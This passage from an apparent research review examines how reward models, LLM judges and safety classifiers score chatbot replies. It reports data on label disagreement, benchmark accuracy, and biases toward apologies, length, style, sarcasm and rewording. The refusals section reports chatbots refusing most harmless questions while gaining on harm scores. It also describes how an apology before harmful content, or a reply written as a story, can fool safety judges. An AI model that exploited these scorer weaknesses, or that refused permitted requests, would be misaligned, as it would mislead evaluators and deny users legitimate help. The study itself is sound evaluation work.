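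This result is reassuring about the zero, but the test was easy because the training loss uses safe-or-unsafe labels to pull zero towards the border between safe and unsafe replies, and those labels came from the same project as the grades. Pandit and colleagues used other prompts and other experts and got a much worse result, with over 90% of a trained chatbot's replies on the unsafe side. The two results could both be right if the zero is well placed for replies like those in the training data but misplaced for others.

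Ji and colleagues also trained a separate safety classifier and compared it with four existing tools. The reference labels came from annotators working with an AI system.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Unsafe pairs caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' | 93% | 94% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Perspective API | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
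| OpenAI Moderation API | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

Judging by these rates, about half of the pairs were unsafe, so the last two tools did little better than a program that labels every pair safe. The classifier in the first row had an advantage because Ji and colleagues trained it on the same dataset.

Their classifier was much less reliable at judging how harmful a reply is. It gave the right severity to 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. An average cost depends on how harmful each reply is. If other scorers have the same weakness, that is an argument for reporting the share of harmful replies, which requires only a yes-or-no judgement of each one.

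### Human labels that reward models reject

Reward models disagree with many of the labels they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested a DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant on the 160,800 HH pairs. The model's training data included HH, yet in 26% of pairs it gave a higher score to the reply that the person had rejected. This is apparently the model that Duan and colleagues used as a general reward, since the design and the four sources of training data match.

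Revel and colleagues also scored the pairs with a version of the model from before its training on HH. They then had GPT-4 Turbo label every reply as helpful or not and harmless or not. When two replies had different labels, they counted the better-labelled one as GPT-4 Turbo's preference, comparing helpfulness before harmlessness. They found no preference in 73% of pairs, so the last column below covers only the other 27%.

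| Reward model's agreement with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training on HH | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before | 8% | 47% |
| Never agreed | 18% | 34% |

Training raised the model's agreement with people from 57% to 74%, but also made it misrank some pairs it had previously ranked correctly. When the trained model disagreed with the human label, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too.

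Training on HH also reversed how harm affected the score. Other features being equal, a harmless reply scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. This helps explain why the DeBERTa column in Duan and colleagues' table behaves almost like a second harmfulness score.

The reward model's agreement with the human labels is slightly fragile. It dropped to 71% when the team had a small language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning.

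Wang and colleagues used a different design and found that reward models disagreed with nearly the same share of human labels. They trained ten reward models from Llama 2 on the HH pairs, each time in a different order, and averaged the score gap between the preferred and rejected replies. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average gap was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the reply the person had rejected higher. The gaps make sense in their examples. The models score a refusal to share a singer's home address about nine points above a reply that gives one, but the gap is almost zero when a user wants a running routine and both replies only ask what kind.

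They then sorted a validation set by these gaps and had GPT-4 compare the same replies. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs whose gaps most favoured the label, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs whose gaps most strongly contradicted the label.

Many of these labels may be mistakes by tired workers, or reward models and GPT-4 may share preferences that people don't. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. When they trained a new reward model on only the most rejected tenth of the labels, it was worse than chance at predicting other human choices, and reversing those labels improved its predictions. So the rejected labels do go against what most of the workers chose.

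Some of them may reflect real preferences rather than mistakes. A worker who consistently values a full answer over a cautious one would also go against the majority, and reversing that worker's labels would erase a real preference. Fresh human judgements on the rejected pairs would help distinguish mistakes from minority views, but neither team collected any.

### RMB and the two RewardBench tests

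*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind MODPO) is a broader test of reward models. Most of its prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Fourteen language models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer on a five-point scale. Two answers to the same prompt formed a pair if their grades differed, but by less than 2.5 points. This gave over 18,000 pairs.

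Three human annotators compared the replies in a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

The test has two parts. In the first, a scorer ranks the two replies in a pair. In the second, called best-of-N, it must rank one good reply above every worse reply in a list.

| Scorer | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
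|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Eurus-7B | 81.8% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| ArmoRM | 78.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% |

ArmoRM, the other general reward model in Duan and colleagues' table, is much better at measuring helpfulness than harmlessness. GPT-4's verdicts put harmlessness first, so this may be one reason ArmoRM's ranking in the table matched them less closely than the DeBERTa ranking did.

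GPT-4o matched the harmlessness labels more often than people did (81.4% against 78.0%). The labels came from a closely related model, so the higher rate doesn't show that GPT-4o judges harm better than people. If GPT-4o and people disagreed with the labels independently, they would agree with each other on only about 68% of pairs (0.814 × 0.78 + 0.186 × 0.22). The two published rates are compatible with any level of agreement between GPT-4o and people from 59% to 97%.

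In Zhou and colleagues' results, scorers that are better at judging helpfulness are usually better at judging harmlessness too, with exceptions such as Eurus. Across all 19 scorers in the results table, the rank correlation between the two pair accuracies works out at +0.69. Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that a scorer can hardly be good at both, because the two rankings have a correlation of −0.57 among the ten best scorers. But picking the best ten by their overall average tends to create a negative correlation, because a scorer that is weak on one quality can only get in by being strong on the other.

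The average for harmlessness also hides large differences between topics. All the scorers that Zhou and colleagues examined closely were weak on privacy and intellectual property. On sexual content, some were right over 70% of the time, while others did worse than chance. Two scorers with the same average accuracy could therefore rank chatbots differently on a set of prompts with many privacy questions.

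RewardBench contains much clearer cases than RMB. According to Frick and colleagues, its safety section contains pairs of replies both to requests that a chatbot should refuse and to requests that it should not. Zhou and colleagues had people check a sample of the harmlessness pairs in each benchmark, and the checkers agreed with 89.1% of the labels in RewardBench and 78.0% in RMB. RMB also includes comparisons between two harmless replies, which people find harder to agree on. A high score on RewardBench's safety section is evidence that a scorer can tell a refusal from compliance. It is weaker evidence that the scorer can choose between two refusals, which is often the task with well-trained chatbots.

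*RewardBench 2* is harder than the first version, with average scores about 20 points lower, partly because of its format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the benchmark's 1,865 cases, which are in six groups, including one for safety. Except in a small group that tests ties, each case has one preferred reply and three rejected ones, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. A scorer that judges 80% of pairs correctly would get about 51% if the three comparisons in a case were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and probably somewhat more in practice because all three involve the same preferred reply.

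### GPT-4 and human readers

Wang and colleagues also had human annotators and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 compare the same chatbot answers to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harm. The annotators didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, and GPT-4 received the answers in random order. GPT-4 agreed with people 91% of the time, and people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

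Those rates are far above the 69% and 66.53% from Safe RLHF. The most likely reason is that many of Wang and colleagues' comparisons were between a trained chatbot and its starting version, whose replies often differ plainly, while preference data usually contains two replies from the same chatbot. Agreement was much lower in AlpacaFarm, but GPT-4 again came close to the human rate, with 65% against 66% for a second person. So GPT-4 seems to agree with a human reader about as often as a second person does, and how often that is depends on which replies are being compared.

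The 91% looks a little high given the results tables in the same paper. In one comparison on helpfulness, 52 of GPT-4's 100 verdicts were ties, compared with 39 of the human verdicts, so at least 13 verdicts must differ. Across the eight comparisons with the starting model on harmlessness and helpfulness, the totals imply an average agreement of at most 92.75%. If the 91% covers these comparisons and counts ties, GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed only slightly more than the minimum implied by the totals. More likely, the figure leaves out ties or comes from other comparisons.

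Win rates matched more closely than individual verdicts. The table shows the win rate over the starting model after each of four rounds of training, with ties counted as half a win:

| Round | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Harmlessness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
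| 4 | 79.5% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 76.5% |

GPT-4 and the annotators never differ by more than four points. Both rank round 3 best and round 1 worst for helpfulness and harmlessness. They order rounds 2 and 4 differently on each quality, but those rounds were too close to separate with 100 prompts.

Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how much depends on the instruction. These are the results for their four PPO-trained chatbots against the preferred replies in the data:

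| Reward model used in training | GPT-4: win / tie / loss | People: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 56 / 11 / 33 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 62 / 8 / 30 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 78 / 0 / 22 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 79 / 5 / 16 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

GPT-4 and the postgraduates again ranked the chatbots in the same order. But GPT-4 found far fewer ties than people did, while in Wang and colleagues' tests it usually found more. Wang and colleagues' instruction offered a tie as one of three answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' only told GPT-4 to select the better reply. GPT-4 counted most of the missing ties as losses, and for the chatbot trained on Starling it reported eight times as many losses as people did. A team relying on GPT-4 would therefore have got the right ranking of the four chatbots but a badly wrong estimate of how often its own chatbot does worse than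 the reference.

In the Elo scores from Safe RLHF, GPT-4 and people likewise agreed on the direction of every change but not on its size. All of these checks used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 or early 2024. A newer judge needs its own comparison with people, since GPT-4o and human readers disagreed about BFPO's helpfulness in Liang and colleagues' tests.

### Why a high correlation can hide bad choices

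Some studies report how closely a scorer's ratings follow human ratings over a whole set of replies. That number can be very high even when the scorer picks the wrong reply every time. Suppose two chatbots answer three prompts, and people and a judge rate each reply out of ten:

| Prompt | Chatbot A, people | Chatbot B, people | Chatbot A, judge | Chatbot B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
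| Tax question | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Burglary advice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Over the six replies, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is 0.94. But the judge rates B above A on every prompt, while people always prefer A, so the judge ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order. The correlation is high because both the judge and people tend to rate replies about bread higher than replies about burglary. That doesn't help when comparing chatbots that answered the same prompts, or when picking the best of several replies to one prompt.

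Liu and colleagues chose Starling-34B as their automatic evaluator partly by comparing its rewards with human scores. They divided the replies in each test set into five groups and compared each group's average reward with its average human score. The averages agreed reasonably well for Starling-34B and poorly for GPT-J. That is a good reason to reject GPT-J, but Starling-34B could match the group averages and still often give the higher reward to the worse of two replies.

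The best-of-N results in RMB test more directly how well a scorer chooses between replies to the same prompt, and they change the ranking of the scorers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes fourth of 19 on harmlessness pairs but twelfth on best-of-N. Gemini 1.5 Pro falls from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on best-of-N. A scorer can fail on a list by overrating just one bad reply.

Mistakes on single prompts do less damage to a comparison of whole chatbots, provided they are random. If a judge matches people's choices with the same accuracy on every prompt and there are no ties, then:

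reported win rate − 50% = (2 × accuracy − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

Suppose people would prefer a chatbot to the baseline on 60% of prompts. The chatbot's measured win rate would be about 58% with a judge that is 91% accurate, and 54% with one that is 70% accurate. Both results correctly favour the chatbot, but the less accurate judge needs about 600 prompts to distinguish its result from an even split, while the more accurate one needs about 140.

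The formula fails when the judge's mistakes favour one chatbot. If the 70% judge makes all its errors on prompts where people prefer the baseline, the measured win rate will be 90%, but if it makes them all where people prefer the chatbot, the measured rate will be 30%. The judge agrees with people 70% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from a published agreement rate which of these judges we have.

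## What length, style and refusals do to the scores

Researchers can find out which chatbots a scorer's errors favour by scoring a reply, changing one feature that shouldn't matter, and scoring it again. If the meaning stays the same, a consistent change in the score must come from that feature.

### Apologies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, ran such tests on eleven judges, using 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. In one test they added an apology to the start of a reply and changed nothing else. One altered reply began with an apology that a chatbot could not respond to a request for conspiracy-theory tweets, and then supplied the tweets. Each judge compared the original with the altered reply and either chose the safer one or called a tie. The right answer was always a tie, because the apology removed none of the content.

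The table shows seven of the judges. The net win rate is the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the researchers added the apology to every reply from one chatbot and the judge compared those replies with a different chatbot's.

| Judge | Net win rate of the apologetic copy | Change in a chatbot's win rate (points) |
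|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | +4 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |

The effect is smaller in the last column because two chatbots' replies usually differ in ways that matter more than an apology, but it is still large enough to distort a ranking. If two chatbots are equally safe and only one apologizes, a shift of 15 points gives the apologetic one a win rate of 65%, or a lead of about 108 Elo points. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't remove this bias, because the apology moves with its reply.

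A fake citation had a weaker effect. It left some judges' verdicts unchanged and, surprisingly, lowered the chatbot's win rate with others by up to 8 points.

Checking a judge against human labels wouldn't have exposed its sensitivity to apologies. Command R Plus almost ignored the apology, yet it agreed with the human majority on only 62% of pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4 Turbo. Most safe replies in a typical test set are refusals, and many refusals open with an apology, so a judge can match the human labels by reacting to the apology.

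The experiment has two weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report no human ratings of the altered replies, so we don't know how often people would have called the apologetic copy safer. Chatbots also rarely apologize and then comply in full. More often, both replies are refusals and only one contains an apology, and the results don't show how large the effect is in that case.

The experiment tested only judges, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would make the same mistake. The Beaver cost model might even make the opposite one, since Pandit and colleagues found that it scored most refusals as unsafe. If so, GPT-4 would rate a chatbot that apologizes often as safer, while the cost model would rate it as more harmful. Researchers could easily test this by deleting the stock apologies from the DPO-Full and DPO-Semi chatbots' replies and scoring the replies again.

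### Length

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had a language model make replies wordier without adding information. For all eleven judges, this changed a chatbot's win rate on safety by no more than about 2 points. When judges compared a reply with its own wordier copy, most were neutral or slightly preferred the original. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original most strongly, with a net win rate of −25% for the longer copy.

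Length matters more when a judge rates overall quality. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one chatbot's answers to the Arena-Hard questions and had GPT-4o mini compress them as far as possible without changing or removing any factual claim. The chatbot's score fell by 63%, even though the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a merit and warned against favouring longer replies. Compression can also remove useful explanation and formatting, so the drop isn't purely an effect of length. But it suggests that a brief refusal is at a disadvantage when a judge rates overall quality, and much less so when it rates only safety.

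For reward models, most of the evidence is correlational. An early example is *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), which plots the length of 4,000 chatbot replies against their scores from a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH data. Longer replies tended to score higher, which could mean that the reward model favors length, that the longer replies were better, or both.

The usual way to correct for length is to estimate how scores vary with it and subtract that effect. Suppose scores tend to rise by 0.3 for every 100 words, and a 300-word reply scores 2.0 while a 100-word reply scores 1.6. Subtracting 0.9 from the longer reply's score and 0.3 from the shorter one's leaves 1.1 and 1.3, so the shorter reply now scores higher.

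A correction of this type raised the RewardBench accuracy of nearly all 33 reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). This is better evidence of length bias than a correlation between length and score, because removing the effect of length should have lowered accuracy if length were a reliable sign of quality. But the gain may not carry over to measuring harm. Refusals are usually short, so some of the improvement could come from a general preference for short replies, which would also favour needless refusals.

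A simple test for length bias splits the labelled pairs by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter reply. A scorer that always picks the longer reply would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies this test to a reward model trained to discount length. The model's accuracy differed less between the two groups than that of the standard models, and chatbots trained with it had higher length-controlled win rates. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that existing reward models that more often chose a concise good reply over a wordy bad one tended to produce chatbots that did relatively better once the judge's win rate was corrected for length.

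Newer methods haven't eliminated length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes four sets of results for reward models already trained to reduce it. The rank correlation between length and reward was still between 0.27 and 0.47. After a further correction it was between 0.31 and 0.50, and none of the four correlations fell. Some correlation is expected if longer replies are often better, so these figures don't measure the bias itself, but they give no sign that the further correction reduced it.

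Current evidence suggests that length tends to shift scores from general reward models and judges of overall quality in the same direction, but mostly does not affect scores from judges that rate only safety. Correcting for length is therefore more likely to bring general reward scores and overall win rates closer to real quality than to resolve a disagreement about harm.

### Tone, facts and safety

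Feuer and colleagues also changed Arena-Hard's instruction to have the judge compare the replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving its overall verdict. They defined good style as varied, creative and friendly writing without formulaic lists. Averaged over four judges, chatbots' overall scores correlated most strongly with their scores for style (0.999), followed by completeness (0.96), correctness (0.88), safety (0.73) and conciseness (0.11).

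These figures don't show that the judges cared only about style. The same model produced all the ratings in one response, so a good general impression could have raised the style score, rather than good style improving the general impression. The lower figure for safety is also unsurprising, because most chatbots received nearly the same safety score, so safety could do little to decide between them.

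Their rewriting experiment is stronger evidence because it changed one feature of the same answers at a time. The last column shows how each loss would change a chatbot's starting win rate of 50%.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score | Win rate if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% | 46% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5% |
| Compressed | 63% | 18.5% |
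| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 2% |

A sarcastic but correct answer did far worse than a polite answer with an important error. Most users would surely rank them the other way around. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model that may have missed many of the errors, whereas sarcasm is easy to detect. A stronger judge might penalize wrong facts much more. The experiment supports the claim that style outweighs facts, but it doesn't test whether style outweighs harm, because none of the changes made an answer more dangerous.

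Feuer and colleagues compared judge scores with a separate measure of safety. They built SOS-Bench from existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all of which have reference answers. The table shows a chatbot trained by supervised fine-tuning and five versions of it with further preference training. ORPO, KTO and RDPO, like IPO, are alternatives to standard DPO.

| Further training | Safety tests | Arena-Hard score |
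|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| RDPO | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 48.5 | 15.7 |

All five methods raised the judge's score substantially, but only IPO raised the safety score, by 0.6 points. A reader who saw only the judge's scores might assume the chatbots had become better aligned in general.

Another table in the paper appears to report different figures for two of the same chatbots. It gives the starting chatbot an Arena-Hard score of 9.2 instead of 4.4, and the DPO version a safety score of 48.5 instead of 46.8. By those figures, DPO improved safety slightly. In the same table, DPO raised the safety score of a chatbot called Magpie by 5.0 points and the judge's score by 22.8. Across the table's six chatbots, the rank correlation between safety and the judge's score is −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so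 few chatbots.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judge preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety. This is a fair warning about Arena-Hard, but its judge gives a general preference on difficult everyday requests. Few of these are dangerous, so the judge has little opportunity to reward safety. One of the safety tests also gives higher scores for wrong answers about hazardous subjects. Preference training usually reduced the chatbots' general knowledge, which could have raised some of their scores on this test.

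Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested style on judges that have a narrower job, which is to mark a single reply as harmful or safe. They took 50 harmful and 50 safe replies and had a language model rewrite each one as a list, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had almost no effect on how harmful people found the replies. The effect of the story style on four judges was as follows, converted from the published error rates into counts:

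| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Missed as stories | Replies marked harmful, original | Marked harmful as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 55 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 55 of 100 | 47 of 100 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 54 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The true number of harmful replies is 50 throughout. A chatbot that tends to answer in stories would therefore score 16 points less harmful with the HarmBench judge and 4 points more harmful with LLaMA Guard 3. Lists had little effect on any judge, and the news style mainly affected HarmBench, which missed 12 harmful replies instead of 6. With only 50 harmful replies, the change for WildGuard could be due to chance, but the change for HarmBench is too large for that.

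Style can therefore also change the harmful-response rates that laboratories now publish, if a program decides which replies are harmful.

### Rewording

Reward models also change their preferences when only the wording changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant text and altered formatting. The changes were meant to preserve which reply was better, so a reliable reward model should have ranked the replies in the same order as before.

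All ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the changed pairs. In the mathematics section, every correct solution originally had its final answer in one format and every wrong solution had it in another. When they swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. It had apparently learned to recognize the format as well as the mathematics. The models' ranking also changed. Among the seven that return a single number, the most accurate model on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

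The ten included three language models that read both replies and name the better one, as a judge does. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of the others, so rewording seems to make both kinds of scorer less accurate. The two kinds may still disagree after the rewording, because they can lose the same amount of accuracy on different pairs of replies.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores:

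loss = (R(reply) − rating)² + 10 × (R(reply) − R(paraphrase))²

If humans rate a reply 3 and the model scores it 3.2 but its paraphrase 2.7, the loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.25, or 2.54. Nearly all of the loss comes from the gap between the two scores, so training mostly closes that gap. The table compares the resulting model with a standard reward model trained on the same ratings.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original pairs | Standard, altered pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, altered pairs |
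|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |

In the three sections other than safety, the paraphrase-trained model loses some accuracy on the original pairs but gains more than three points on the altered ones. In the safety section, it is less accurate on both. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no safety examples.

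Paraphrase training improved accuracy on paraphrased safety pairs, though the average doesn't show it. Subtracting the published losses for paraphrases alone gives an accuracy of about 73% for the standard model and 75% for the paraphrase-trained one. On the other changes, the paraphrase-trained model's lower starting accuracy outweighed its greater stability. A team that wants a steadier harmfulness scorer would probably need to repeat the training with paraphrases of refusals and harmful answers.

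The paraphrase-trained model also led to better replies, winning up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 replies or supplied such picks as training data for a chatbot. Llama 3 70B judged these comparisons and had also written the paraphrases, so an independent judge or human readers should check whether the gain holds.

### Refusals

A refusal changes what the user gets, so it is more than a matter of style. Whether it deserves a high score depends on what raters are asked to judge. Even raters asked about harmlessness need to know what to do when both replies are safe.

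In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive reply when two replies were equally harmless. They wanted a chatbot that would explain its objection to a dangerous request instead of declining with a stock phrase. The paper says this instruction is why its helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless chatbots, both trained on human feedback, did not differ more on harmlessness. The helpful-and-harmless chatbot was often evasive, so it lost comparisons it might otherwise have tied or won.

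A hypothetical example shows how much such a rule can change a ranking. Chatbot C refuses all of 100 dangerous requests in one short sentence. Chatbot D gives a harmful answer to 20 of them and a harmless, thoughtful reply to the other 80. If raters consider only harm and ties count as half a win, C wins 60% of the comparisons. If raters prefer the less evasive reply whenever both are harmless, C wins only 20%. D then ranks first on "harmlessness", although only D gave harmful answers. The rule is a sensible way to train a chatbot to be both safe and useful, but any ranking based on it should also include each chatbot's rate of harmful replies.

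Ordinary users judge refusals more harshly than a safety rater would. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples to identify refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that the win rate fell from 36% to 8% when a reply was an ethical refusal, one that cites safety or moral concerns. These figures aren't adjusted for the prompts, and requests that trigger a refusal differ from the rest, so refusing may not account for the whole drop.

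A second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than those users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, in which a chatbot explains, for example, that it has no live data. The contrast suggests that judges give credit specifically for citing a moral reason, which Pasch calls moderation bias. If they just liked modest or cautious wording, they should have favoured both kinds of refusal.

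"Bias" may be too strong a word if the aim is to measure harmlessness. An Arena vote comes from the person who made the request, who wanted an answer and is poorly placed to judge the danger to others. The judge's verdict may well be better than the user's when the request is harmful, but the user is probably right when the request is harmless and merely sounds alarming. In that case, a judge that rewards the refusal will hide the failure that an over-refusal rate is meant to catch.

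Kireyev studied whether users keep writing after a refusal, rather than how they vote. A chatbot may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another, so the study compared such conversations in two public collections. This gave 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Users may write again only to retry the refused request, so another message isn't always a sign of satisfaction.

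People's reactions depend on how the chatbot refuses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, which is a good reason not to measure quality by satisfaction alone. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that how the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%. People reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to replies that partly answered the request.

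A refusal should raise the score from a reward model trained on harm labels and lower the score from one trained on helpfulness labels. In practice this is unreliable, since two of the PPO chatbots in Liang and colleagues' tests gained on both Beaver scores while refusing most harmless questions. Refusals are therefore more likely than length or style to make a helpfulness score, a judge's harmlessness verdict and users' votes disagree.

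### Several judges and separate questions

If judges have different biases, a vote among them should cancel some of the errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this with three majority-vote juries. One contained the larger model from each of the five families, and another contained the smaller models. For the third, they picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Sonnet and Llama tended to favour answers in opposite positions.

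This third jury was the least sensitive to superficial changes, but it still reacted to apologies and to the order of the replies. The individual results suggest that this was because most of the jurors shared these biases, which a majority vote can't remove. Sonnet and Llama both favoured apologetic copies, so together they could outvote Command R Plus. In the test with two chatbots, Llama and Command R Plus leaned towards the first reply, and only Sonnet leaned towards the second. The researchers chose the jurors using the same tests on which the jury then did well, so its advantage might shrink on new data.

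The juries did little to improve agreement with people. They matched the human majority on 70% or 71% of pairs, and Llama 3 70B alone matched it on 71%. The reason to use a jury is to avoid depending on one judge's quirks, but a team has to measure those quirks before it can choose a balanced panel.

Averaging several runs of one judge would reduce the small random variation between runs, but not the preference for apologies. Even at the setting that should remove randomness, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, though its win rates moved by only half a point.

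The most natural way to deal with scores that mix several qualities is to ask about each quality separately. This helped human raters modestly in one study, where Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. There is less evidence that it helps LLM judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking them narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, but didn't test the idea. Feuer and colleagues' judges rated five qualities separately, and their style ratings still matched the overall verdict almost perfectly. But those judges gave all the ratings in one response, so a separate request for each quality might work better.

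A more precise instruction may not be enough either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information and different definitions of safety. The judges could learn from the information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. A team that tells its judge to mark down evasive refusals should therefore run the same comparisons with and without that instruction. If hardly any verdicts change on pairs where one refusal is clearly more evasive, the judge is probably still applying its own standard.
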